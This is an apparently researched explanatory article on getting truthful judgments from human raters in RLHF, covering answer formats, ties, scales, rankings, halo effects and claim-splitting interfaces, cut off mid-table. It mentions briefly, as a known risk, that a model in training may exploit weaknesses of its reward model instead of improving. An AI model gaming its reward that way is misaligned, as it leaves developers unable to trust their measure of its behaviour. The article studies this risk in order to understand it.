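# Getting truthful answers from human raters of AI systems when the questions are complex

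## What a truthful rating is and how complexity can spoil it

Developers of large language models pay people, called raters, to judge what the models write, and use these judgments to measure and train the models. The best-known training method that uses them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards outputs that people rated higher. Most model providers still depend heavily on RLHF, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), though they reveal little about how they run it. One major provider also uses Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges outputs against a set of written principles. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), the two dominant kinds of feedback for tasks where no program can check the answer are a choice between two outputs and a set of scores against a rubric, or list of criteria.

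All of this depends on the quality of the raters' reports. A rating is truthful if it matches the preference or belief the rater holds after giving the material reasonable attention. It can be truthful without being correct, as when a rater reads two answers carefully, misses a mistake in one and picks that one. But sincerity alone isn't enough, because a rater who skims and honestly reports a first impression hasn't given the material reasonable attention.

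Answer complexity is how much a rater must read, keep in mind, compare and report to answer one question, and it includes the work of figuring out how the answer affects their pay. It can interfere with truthful answers in several ways, and a designer who confuses them will probably spend money on the wrong fix.

### From a choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, sets out the standard procedure. A team of about 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The contractors also compared several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and predicts how well people will like the response, expressed as a single number called the reward. In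 the last step, the language model wrote new responses, the reward model scored them in place of the raters, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely.

Turning choices into numbers takes a statistical assumption. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two responses. Suppose rA is 2.1 and rB is 1.0. The difference is 1.1, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/1.33, or 75%. Equal rewards give 50%. In training, the developer starts with the raters' choices and searches for the rewards that make those choices as probable as possible.

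The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparisons can therefore reveal only differences in reward. A thousand raters may establish that answer A is better than answer B without showing whether either is fit to send to a patient, which is one reason to ask raters for more than a choice.

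Errors in the ratings also affect the language model being trained, whether or not developers use a reward model. Liu and colleagues warn that a model in training may learn to exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. The standard procedure adds a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which updates the language model directly from the recorded pairs.

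### A form with nine entries

A single choice is about the least a rater can supply. Suppose instead that a patient has asked an AI system whether a common painkiller is safe alongside blood-pressure tablets. The rater sees two AI answers, A and B, and fills in this form:

| Entry | What the rater fills in | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The better answer, A or B | A preference |
| 2–4 | Scores for A from 1 to 7 on correctness, relevance and explanation of risks | Beliefs, mixed with some taste |
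| 5–7 | The same three scores for B | Beliefs, mixed with some taste |
| 8 | Confidence in the choice, as a percentage | A belief about the rater's own judgment |
| 9 | The share of other raters who will agree with the choice | A prediction |

A rating task can require many more than nine entries. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. They also gave each response an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and eleven yes-or-no labels, including one for whether it gave harmful advice. A prompt with four responses therefore required 48 entries in addition to the ranking.

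### Preference, belief and prediction

In entry 1 the rater reports a preference, and nothing outside the rater can settle whether the report is true. The correctness scores are different, because whether the painkiller interferes with the tablets does not depend on what the rater would like. In entry 9 the rater predicts what other people will answer. Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of course notes on experimental economics, classes a guess about someone else's action or performance as a belief about an event, which is formally right. In practice, though, medical evidence settles whether an answer is correct, while entry 9 is settled by a tally of raters, who can all be wrong about the answer's correctness.

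The wording of a question often leaves open which of these it asks for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what the community thinks, or hold some authority to decide, as representatives of the public, how a system should behave. "Which best fits company policy?" belongs to the first role. It asks raters to predict what the designers would say, although it looks like a request for an opinion. "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" belongs to the second role.

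InstructGPT's contractors had instructions to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne objects that a contractor could not tell whose standard to apply, so some would report company policy, others their own view, and others their guess at public opinion. Coyne suspects that such vagueness explains part of the low agreement between raters in many projects. Entry 1 on the nine-entry form currently has the same defect, because "better" could mean better in the rater's opinion, better for this patient, or better by the company's guidelines.

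Careful wording will not completely separate preference from belief. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which priming people with different beliefs about what an AI agent could do shifted their stated preferences. This makes sense, because people have good reason to prefer a difficult path if they expect the agent to follow it without mistakes, but not if they expect mistakes.

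A payment rule is incentive compatible if, under stated assumptions, telling the truth serves the rater best. The conditions a rule must meet depend on the kind of report.

A payment scheme encourages truthful preferences if raters do best by choosing their true favorite in every decision. *Incentives in Experiments* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2014) observes that an experiment with a single paid choice always meets this condition. But that result is for economics laboratories, where subjects receive the thing they choose. A rater who picks answer A receives a fee, not the answer. If the fee is flat, the rater has no financial reason to lie but also none to think hard, so the laboratory result is less reassuring for someone designing a rating task than it seems.

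The condition for beliefs is stricter. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) requires that every belief a person might hold have a matching report that is better for that person than any other. A scoring rule, a formula that pays for a stated probability according to what turns out to be true, can meet this condition. Forecasters paid by a "proper" scoring rule maximize their expected payment by reporting what they believe, according to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021). The same condition applies to predictions of other people's answers, but the payment then depends on a count of those answers. The truthful report in entry 9 is therefore whatever the rater expects the others to write, including careless and mistaken answers. These formulas have such properties in theory, but *Evaluating Behavioral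 Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reports that the most popular ones for beliefs do not work as intended with real people.

### Where the complexity comes from

The material to read is the most visible part of answer complexity. On the nine-entry form, it is two medical answers plus whatever the rater needs to know to assess them. Length is only part of the difficulty, and a short program can be harder to rate than a long letter. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* research agenda gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run.

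The number of answers required is another source of complexity. For each of the six scores, the rater has to decide what a 5 means and apply that meaning to both A and B. Cutting the scores would shorten the form, but the rater would still have to weigh correctness against the explanation of risks to fill in entry 1, and would have to do it without writing anything down.

Answers also depend on each other. Entries 8 and 9 both refer back to entry 1, and a rater who scores B higher on all three criteria but then picks A has either used a fourth criterion or made a mistake. This dependence also affects training. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, but all 36 come from one rater in one sitting. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled such pairs into a single dataset as if they were separate judgments, the reward model overfitted after one pass, meaning it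 fitted those examples too closely to predict new ones well. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from each prompt together.

Payment can also make a person's answer to one question depend on the others. Economists at the Ohio State University describe a person who must choose several times between a safe treasury bill and a risky stock. Someone who hates risk might take the stock every time, because a bundle of stocks can be fairly safe, and the experimenter would draw the wrong conclusion from each choice. Something similar could happen on the nine-entry form if the developer pays a bonus whenever most other raters made the same choice. Entry 9 makes the rater think about what the others will pick, and to earn the bonus, the rater would go back and put that answer in entry 1.

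The last part is the payment rule, because a rater who states 80% confidence may have to work out what 80% earns compared with 70%. Under the rule that Danz and colleagues tested, each stated belief set two probabilities of winning $8, one for each possible outcome. Their subjects were undergraduates guessing which of two urns a computer had selected, and they did not have to read medical advice first, as a rater of an AI system might.

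### Four ways an answer can fail

When a rater marks A as the better answer, the mark looks the same whether the rater weighed both answers or something went wrong. Four quite different things could have gone wrong.

The rater may not know enough to judge the answer. AISI assumes in its research that the model normally knows more about the task than the people rating it. People who lack expertise don't judge experts at random but partly by tone, confidence and crispness, so a fluent wrong answer about drug interactions could persuade many raters at once. A bonus cannot supply the missing knowledge, and hiring more people who also lack it repeats the error. The designer has to ask smaller questions, give the rater help, or find a rater who knows the subject.

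Sometimes a rater is able to judge but does not try. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means giving an answer that is good enough to finish the task without doing the full judgment. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models this by assuming that, for each item, the rater either compares the pair carefully or chooses at random, and that which of the two happened is unobserved. The paper cites work that puts noise above 20% in many preference datasets. Checks and pay can help here because the rater lacks only effort. But it is hard to know whom to pay, since a preference has no true label to compare it with. The paper also lists exhaustion and lack of expertise together as causes of poor ratings. Random choice is a good model of exhausted raters but a doubtful one of raters who lack expertise, since they are more likely to favor the answer that sounds confident.

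A third rater reads carefully but has no settled view to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes this possibility. The rater cannot find a preference that does not exist by trying harder, so the designer must reword the question, give the answer less weight or discard it.

Finally, a rater may know exactly what they think but gain by reporting something else. The gain may be money, as with the bonus for matching the majority, or influence over how the model will behave. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists strategic and ideologically motivated raters alongside inattentive ones. Training and closer attention do not prevent this kind of misreporting, and may make the rater better at it. Preventing it requires changing the rule for how answers affect the rater's payment or the model.

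Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these failures affect the result very differently. In the earlier pair, 75% of careful raters prefer A and the reward difference is 1.1. If 30% of the ratings are coin flips, A's share falls to 67.5% and the estimated difference to about 0.73. A is still ahead, and with enough ratings the estimated order will be right. If that 30% instead comes from people who want B to win and always choose it, A's share drops to 52.5% and the difference to 0.10. Once such people make up more than a third of the raters, B gets the higher reward, and collecting more ratings only makes the developer surer of the wrong order. Honest raters who are all misled by B's confident tone have the same effect.

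A designer cannot tell which failure is present from the usual summary figure, the rate at which raters agree. OpenAI's training contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If each comparison is treated as a two-way choice, that rate could arise in two ways. In the first case, every rater is careful and opinion on each pair splits about 84 to 16. In the second, all careful raters would give the same answer, but each rater flips a coin on about a third of the items. A bonus for agreeing with the majority would help in the second case by rewarding careful reading, but in the first it would pay the 16% to hide what they think.

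## Choosing the form of the answer

A designer can ask raters to choose between two AI outputs (with or without the option of a tie or "don't know"), rate an output on a scale, rank several outputs, or score an output on several criteria. These forms record different information about the same opinion, and even a careful rater will make errors specific to each form.

### A choice between two outputs

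A rater who chooses between two outputs has to weigh every difference between them but reports only which is better, so the developer never learns which differences mattered. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined what affects overall judgments like this. One group of crowdworkers scored AI outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important, and another group marked ten kinds of error in the same outputs. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The study used scores rather than choices, but a rater who picks the better of two medical answers makes the same trade-off between factual errors and other faults, and the reward model learns it.

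People give more weight to what they read first, so Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, recommend randomizing which model's output appears as option A.

If two outputs are equally good, a rater with no tie option still has to pick one. This does little harm when many raters judge the same pair, because their picks split about evenly. But with only one rater per pair, the developer records an arbitrary pick as a preference.

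### Ties and "don't know"

A tie option gives the rater nothing extra to read, but ties are hard to interpret. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports tie rates on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The median is 11.4% across pairs of models with plenty of votes, and 21.1% for closely matched pairs. This difference is consistent with ties meaning equal quality, but *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that a rating system predicted outcomes 1–3% better when it ignored ties, in three datasets where ties made up 30–40% of contests. If a tie reliably meant equal quality, ignoring ties should have made the predictions worse. Some of these votes probably mean that both answers were bad, or that the visitor couldn't tell which was better.

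The developer also has to decide how to count ties. Suppose 100 raters compare A and B: 45 prefer A, 35 prefer B and 20 call it a tie. If the developer drops the ties, A's win rate is 56%. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, as in *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its model of that name, A's win rate is 55%. If ties count against A, its win rate falls to 45%, and B looks better.

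The standard Bradley-Terry formula doesn't allow for ties, so developers often discard them before training. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) extends the formula to include them, and models trained this way tended to beat ordinary DPO once ties made up more than a fifth of the data. However, a language model supplied the tie labels, so the experiment doesn't show that ties from human raters are as useful.

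The form should have separate boxes for "equally good" and "don't know". Otherwise, a pharmacist who judges two answers about painkillers to be equally good is recorded the same way as a student who can't tell whether either is right. Bored raters can tick either box to avoid comparing the answers, so the designer needs to watch how often each rater uses them.

### A number on a scale

A score can show whether either answer is any good, but only if the rater applies the same standard to every item. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again after a short interval, and other work that found ratings in the middle of the scale were less stable than extreme ones.

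Good models cause a different problem. Their outputs get scores near the top of the scale, so the scores no longer distinguish better outputs from worse ones. *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026) calls this the ceiling effect. It was already visible with a weak model, Alpaca-7B, when Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human scores from 1 to 7 for its outputs in *Peering Through Preferences*. About 80% of the scores were above 4.

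The same researchers separately collected choices between the same outputs, with "equal" allowed, and checked whether the two forms gave the same winner. They did in only 40.6% of 500 human comparisons. In another 45%, one form gave a tie and the other a winner, which is partly an effect of using a coarse scale. In the remaining 14% or so, the two forms gave opposite winners. Some of those reversals must be ordinary disagreement between raters, since even with choices alone, a fourth rater matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side said "equal".

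The form of the answer still affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues built one system with a reward model trained on choices and another with a reward model trained on scores. When human raters made choices, the first system improved on the starting model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the second by 5.3. When they gave scores, the first improved by 4.3 points and the second by 5. A developer who trains and evaluates with the same form may therefore overestimate how good the system is.

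The range of numbers seems to matter less. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The reliability of their average scores, where 1 is perfect, was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953. These figures are high because averaging 12 people removes most individual error. Under the same statistical model, they imply a reliability of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single rater, which is a better guide for a project with one rater per item. The students could also give fractions, so they could make distinctions as fine on the 0–5 scale as on the 0–10 scale. The study's main result is that average human and AI scores agreed best on the 0–5 scale. This is a reason to use that scale when comparing people with AI judges, but it isn't evidence that people answer more truthfully on it.

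### The arithmetic of a ranking

A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. Each output forms a pair with K − 1 others, and dividing by two corrects for counting every pair twice. OpenAI's shortest rankings, of four outputs, therefore gave 6 pairs (4 × 3/2), and its longest, of nine, gave 36 (9 × 8/2). Ranking seems efficient because the rater reads only nine outputs to produce those 36 comparisons.

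A ranking of nine outputs implies an answer for all 36 pairs, but those answers aren't independent judgments. If the rater puts A above B and B above C, then A is above C even if the rater never compared them. Eight comparisons between neighbors determine all 36 pairs in a ranking of nine, and three determine all six pairs in a ranking of four. If a rater judged those six pairs separately, the choices could come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but only 24 of them match a possible ranking. The other 40 all contain a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Circles are useful evidence that a rater is unsure or keeps changing criteria, and a ranking can't show them.

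Pairs from the same ranking also share the rater's mistakes. A rater who misreads the best of nine answers and puts it last gets eight pairs wrong, and a rater who prefers short answers biases many more. If a different rater had judged each of the 36 pairs, their mistakes and preferences would partly cancel out. This is why shuffling the pairs as if they were independent caused problems for OpenAI's reward model. A prompt with nine answers also counts six times as much as a prompt with four, unless the developer gives less weight to each pair from a longer ranking.

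Raters have to remember the outputs they are comparing. Hosking and colleagues expected that showing five full outputs at once would tire raters and make them less engaged, so they showed two at a time. Best-worst scaling is a less demanding compromise, in which the rater sees four outputs and marks only the best and the worst. Those two marks determine the order within five of the six possible pairs. The remaining pair is the middle two outputs, which are the hardest to rank carefully.

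### Scores on several criteria

Separate scores should show why one output is better, provided the rater judges each criterion separately. Often the scores move together instead. A rater who is satisficing may give every criterion a 5. A sincere rater may do almost the same because of the halo effect, in which one striking quality influences their judgment of everything else.

*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) compared scoring five criteria, such as coherence and writing style, in separate tasks with scoring them all in one. Workers scored 50 restaurant reviews and 36 professional profiles, all written by people. Average scores were nearly the same either way, but each worker's scores for the same text differed less across criteria when scored together. The variance was 0.338 instead of 0.538 for reviews, and 0.404 instead of 0.558 for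 profiles. Some of that difference may not be a halo effect, because the single-criterion tasks ran on different days and people's scores drift from day to day. Separate scoring also cost twice as much, at five payments of 2 cents instead of one of 5 cents.

Halo also affects judgments of AI outputs, including judgments of factual accuracy, the criterion that matters most in a medical answer. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that a model had written for a different prompt. The raters rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. In another experiment, the researchers told models to write either cautiously or assertively, then compared the crowdworkers' error counts with careful counts of their own. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers.

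High correlations between criteria are weaker evidence of halo than Ito and Kashima's design, in which the texts stayed the same and only the form changed. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a panel scored ten AI platforms on nine dimensions. The scores were so closely correlated (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.98, where 1 is the maximum) that the paper concludes they measured "roughly one-and-a-half constructs rather than nine". This may be halo, but good products also tend to be good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) makes the same objection about essay scores, and found that estimates of halo for the same human raters were 0.00–0.26 under one statistical calibration and 0.36–0.59 under another.

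Designers can also have raters compare two responses on each criterion instead of scoring them separately. Raters in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) picked A, B or a tie on seven dimensions, then an overall winner and a confidence level, for a total of nine entries. Scoring both responses on the seven dimensions alone would have taken fourteen. With comparisons, though, the developer doesn't learn how good either response is.

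### Two experiments that compare forms

Du (2025) makes the most enthusiastic claim for a new form of answer, in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*. Fifteen professional raters, randomly split into three groups of five, judged pairs of AI responses. One group made a binary choice, one used a five-point scale, and one set two sliders per response, for support and opposition. The remainder out of 100% counted as hesitation, so 30% support and 20% opposition meant 50% hesitation. Du reports average agreement of 0.67 for the binary group, 0.72 for the five-point group and 0.79 for the slider group. Du also reports that the slider group repeated its answers more consistently after a week (0.84, against 0.73 for the binary group and 0.76 for the five-point group) and took less time per item (38 seconds, against 45 and 53 respectively).

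The agreement figures can't support the conclusion. Du measures agreement in the hesitation group by the distance between slider settings, but the formula as printed divides the total distance by twice the number of pairs of raters, which halves the average disagreement. If one rater chooses 80% support and 10% opposition and another chooses the reverse, the formula gives them an agreement of 0.65, about the same as the binary group's actual score. If Du applied the formula as printed, removing the halving would lower the hesitation group's agreement from 0.79 to about 0.58. The time savings don't depend on this formula, but with five people per group and no significance tests, one or two quick raters could explain them. Letting raters express doubt is still a sensible idea, but this study isn't good evidence for using sliders to do it.

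*Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, by Popp, Keck and colleagues at the Fraunhofer research institute in Germany, compared four rating methods, along with interviews and written comments. Twenty participants, five per method, judged the honesty and comprehensibility of eight short texts by four language models. Each quality also had four sub-criteria, making ten criteria in all.

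| Method | What each participant did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | Scored 8 texts on 10 criteria | 26 minutes |
| Agreement | Answered yes, no or "don't know" on the same criteria | 33 minutes |
| Best-worst scaling | Marked the best and worst of 4 texts on 28 pages, for honesty or comprehensibility as a whole | 38 minutes |
| Pairwise choice | Compared all 28 pairs of texts on the criteria | 61 minutes |

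All four methods put GPT-4 first on average and Mistral-7B last, but the order of the two models in between varied by method. Pairwise choice took longest because participants compared every possible pair of the eight texts, which makes 8 × 7/2 = 28 pairs, and some began to skim. Each choice was faster than a score, since the 280 choices (ten per pair) took about 13 seconds each and the 80 scores took about 20 seconds each. A developer can avoid most of the tedium by showing each rater only a few pairs.

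Popp and colleagues recommend the five-point scale as the cheapest method. They estimate that comparing the eight texts reliably would take 13 raters with the scale and 187 with pairwise choice, but this estimate is very rough because it is based on five people per method. Their interviews are more useful to a designer. Participants said that criteria such as readability and fluency overlapped, and 45% had trouble judging whether a text was honest, partly because they would have needed to know what its author intended. Changing the answer form would not have fixed either problem.

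### Leading raters to answer as the algorithm assumes

Besides choosing a form of answer that suits raters, a designer can try to get raters to choose in the way the learning algorithm was designed for. Any such algorithm relies on an assumption about how preferences arise, and if people choose in some other way, it will learn the wrong preferences even from honest answers.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simple game, not with AI text. Participants learned the scoring of a grid world in which a vehicle loses points for moving and gains them for reaching a goal, then compared short clips of its path. One common assumption is that people prefer the clip with the higher total score, called partial return. Another is that they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning its moves are closer to the best possible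 ones. The two assumptions can predict different choices when the vehicle collects a few coins in one clip, and in the other drives straight towards a large prize but hasn't reached it when the clip ends.

In the first study, the researchers displayed either the partial return or the regret of each clip, without telling participants to use it. Each group had about 40 people. Compared with a group that saw no numbers, both groups shifted their choices towards the matching assumption (p < 0.01). This study is a proof of concept, since nobody has these numbers to display in real projects.

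The second study trained participants to work out one of the two quantities, with ten people per group. Each group's choices again shifted towards the matching assumption. In a follow-up, participants trained in one game and then judged clips from another. The training carried over for partial return but not for regret, and the researchers suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game tired people.

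The third study, with nine people per group, changed only the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The effects were small, and only the wording about outcomes produced a significant shift (p < 0.05). In a follow-up with random events, neither new wording significantly moved people towards the assumption it was meant to encourage, and one moved them significantly towards the other assumption. Rewording a question is easy, but a designer can't assume that it will have the intended effect.

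These interventions may remove error, or they may change what the developer measures. In the game, they can remove error. The researchers had taught everyone the true scoring, so they could check whether the algorithm recovered it, and it usually did so more often after the interventions. But training people in partial return made the learned scoring worse, even though their choices fit the assumption better.

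When raters express their real preferences, there is no taught scoring rule to recover. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying the ticket was a bad decision either way. Someone may prefer the winner's story when asked about outcomes and reject both stories when asked about decisions. These answers are consistent because the questions are different. Rewording a question therefore changes what the developer measures, which helps only if the developer needed the new question answered. Training raters is riskier, because a rater who has learned a formula can sincerely report its result, and the developer may mistake the rater's skill at calculating for what the rater wants. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the specific difference between partial return and regret mostly disappears when raters judge single responses, as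 in most language model training. Even then, it can be unclear what a question measures.

### Which of the nine entries should stay

If the developer of the painkiller form wants both to train a model and to know whether its answers are fit for patients, three of the nine entries should stay.

Entry 1, the choice between A and B, stays because the reward model needs it, but "better" should become "better for this patient". The designer should add "tie" and "can't tell" as separate options. Splitting the choice into "slightly better" and "much better" is also worth trying. Cohere found that this split didn't change its ranking of models but made raters more confident in their answers.

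Entries 2 and 5, the correctness scores, stay because raters can't report that both answers are dangerous by choosing between them, and because overall judgments give factual errors too little weight. Someone who knows the subject should fill them in as a separate task, without having just picked a favorite. This costs more, but on the original form a confident tone could raise an answer's correctness score and also make the rater more likely to choose it. Li and colleagues' results don't require changing the 1–7 scale, though the designer should write out what a 4 means, since raters waver in the middle of the scale.

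The relevance scores (entries 3 and 6) can be dropped. When Hosking and colleagues paired a response to the wrong prompt with another response, raters ranked the misplaced one lower more than 97% of the time. Subtler lapses in relevance are harder to spot, but two more scores subject to the halo effect are a poor way to find them. The scores for explaining risks (entries 4 and 7) should also be dropped, because each combines whether the answer mentions a risk with whether the rater likes how it does so. A short list of the risks that a safe answer must mention would work better.

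Entry 8, the confidence percentage, has no clear use once the rater can mark a tie, a slight preference or "can't tell". The developer should restore it only with a plan for using the number and a sound way to pay for it. Entry 9, the prediction of other raters' answers, is the easiest to remove, because it gives the developer no information about the painkiller and can pull entry 1 towards the majority. Only a payment rule that needs such predictions would justify keeping it.

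## Dividing a long judgment into smaller ones

Even with most of the painkiller form's entries gone, the rater still has to compare two long answers. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) breaks that comparison into steps. The rater reads the question and both answers, finds the parts of A and B that deal with the same point, forms a preference about each difference, and combines those preferences into one choice. The rater has to hold a lot in memory to do this. If each answer makes eight claims, there are 64 possible pairings, and some claims in A will have no counterpart in B.

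Splitting the answers into small pieces makes some of these steps easier. But someone still has to combine the pieces, and a rater who looks only at pieces can miss things that are obvious in the whole text.

### How raters read two answers

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied what raters do before they choose. They blurred the text on the screen so that people could read it only by moving the mouse over it. They recruited 300 people to judge ten pairs of AI responses each, with three people per pair. Together, the prompt and two responses averaged 356 words.

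In 54% of trials, raters went back to the prompt or a response after leaving it. They re-read the chosen response in 38.4% of cases, the prompt in 26.1% and the rejected response in 25.4%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% looked at their chosen response last, which suggests they were confirming a decision they had already made. Raters also tended to skip the ends of responses, especially rejected ones. This is worrying for medical answers, where warnings often come at the end.

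Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other (p = 0.001), while switching back and forth between the two responses was more common among raters who disagreed (p = 0.002). A close pair of responses probably causes both the switching and the disagreement, so these results don't show that forcing raters to re-read would make them agree.

The share of words that raters read made no measurable difference to agreement (58% for raters who agreed, 57% for those who didn't). But agreement doesn't show that raters read enough, because two raters who both stop before the warning can still agree. The blurred screen slows people down, and the researchers left out the longest tenth of items, so the exact rates may not apply to ordinary rating of long answers.

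### Splitting, fading and linking claims

The DxHF interface does some of the rater's matching in advance. GPT-4 splits each sentence into claims that each carry one piece of information, keeping the original words where possible. "This painkiller is fine for a few days but can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys" would become three claims. Another model then scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation, and the interface shows the less relevant claims in lighter gray. Finally, the software finds claims in answers A and B with similar meanings, draws a line between them and labels it with a keyword, such as "blood pressure". Hovering over a keyword highlights the linked claims and the passages they came from. Raters can still read the full answers, and can open or close the list of claims with a button.

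Fading is the riskiest of these steps, because a claim that has little to do with the question can still matter a great deal to the patient. If someone asks about blood-pressure tablets without mentioning their stomach ulcer, the interface might show a warning about ulcers in pale gray. Highlights don't always help. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested whether highlighting passages in long source documents helped raters check summaries against them. Raters judged 93% of test items correctly without highlights and 92% with them.

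Shi and colleagues first tested their idea on simulated raters. A language model scored either the whole answers or their separate claims for helpfulness, and the simulated rater chose between the two answers using the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula multiplied each answer's score by β, which sets how reliably the rater picks the higher-scoring answer. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and at β = 10 the choice is close to fully rational. On 50 pairs, the simulated raters that used claims, relevance and links together were the most accurate at every β. When β was below 2, every version of splitting was more accurate than judging whole answers.

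That advantage for unreliable raters may be an artifact of the scoring formula. Shi and colleagues describe an answer's score as the average of its claims' scores, but the formula they print is a sum. Suppose answer A has ten claims that score 0.8 each and answer B has ten that score 0.6. The averages differ by 0.2, so a rater with β = 1 picks A 55% of the time. The sums differ by 2, so the same rater picks A 88% of the time. If the researchers used the printed formula, splitting improved accuracy partly by increasing the difference between the answers' scores.

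The study with real people is better evidence. Each of 160 participants judged five pairs in a plain side-by-side interface and five in DxHF. Their choices matched the recorded preference 61.6% of the time with the plain interface and 66.3% with DxHF (p = 0.029), but each judgment took 18 seconds longer with DxHF. At that rate, DxHF produces one more match for about every 21 judgments, which together take a little over six minutes longer.

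When the researchers left out people who gave the highest certainty rating, the gain rose to 6.4 points (p = 0.006). They conclude that DxHF is especially useful to uncertain raters. But this "uncertain" group contained 138 of the 160 participants, and they report no test of whether it gained more than the others. The study also used only ten pairs, chosen to require no professional knowledge, so it's weak evidence about medical answers.

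Another 36 people tried three versions of DxHF on three pairs each. The full version produced 72 matches in 108 judgments (66.7%), compared with 71 (65.7%) without links and 68 (63.0%) without fading. Participants still rated the full version as more useful. No version had the claims alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit comes from the splitting itself.

### Whose choice counts as correct

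Shi and colleagues call a match with the recorded preferences "accurate" and describe those preferences as the most popular votes, but each item had only one rater, as de Langis and colleagues point out. The data come from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), in which Anthropic researchers had crowdworkers chat with a model and pick the better of two responses at each turn.

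Other people often disagree with those choices. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and the raters in the mouse-tracking study matched the original choices 59% of the time. The DxHF result therefore means that people agreed somewhat more often with whichever crowdworker made the original choice. A rater who read both responses carefully and sincerely preferred the one the crowdworker rejected would count as wrong. A real majority vote would be a steadier standard, but it would still count every sincere minority opinion as an error.

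A match also doesn't mean that the rater noticed the facts. Bai and colleagues didn't expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

DxHF may have helped people see differences they would have noticed with more time. It may also have drawn everyone's attention to the same dark-gray claims, which would raise agreement without making anyone's answer more truthful. A better test would ask each rater to judge a pair in one of the interfaces, then judge it again much later with the full text and plenty of time. The better interface is the one in which raters' quick choices more often match their later, considered ones.

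### Rating medical answers sentence by sentence

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested dividing a judgment on a task very close to the painkiller example. The researchers collected three answers to each of 100 questions from real patients: one from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated the answers for correctness, relevance and explanation of risks, and three of them rated each answer. In one condition they rated the whole answer, and in the other they saw the whole answer but rated up to six randomly chosen sentences, one at a time. The researchers alternated blocks of the two conditions and randomized the order of the questions.

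In the table below, agreement is a kappa statistic, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The ranges come from two ways of counting the sentence ratings. Consistency is how often physicians gave the same rating when they rated six of the answers again at the end.

| Criterion | Agreement, whole answer | Agreement, by sentence | Consistency, whole answer | Consistency, by sentence |
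|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 | 97% | 86% |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 | 86% | 64% |
| Explanation of risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 | 47% | 67% |

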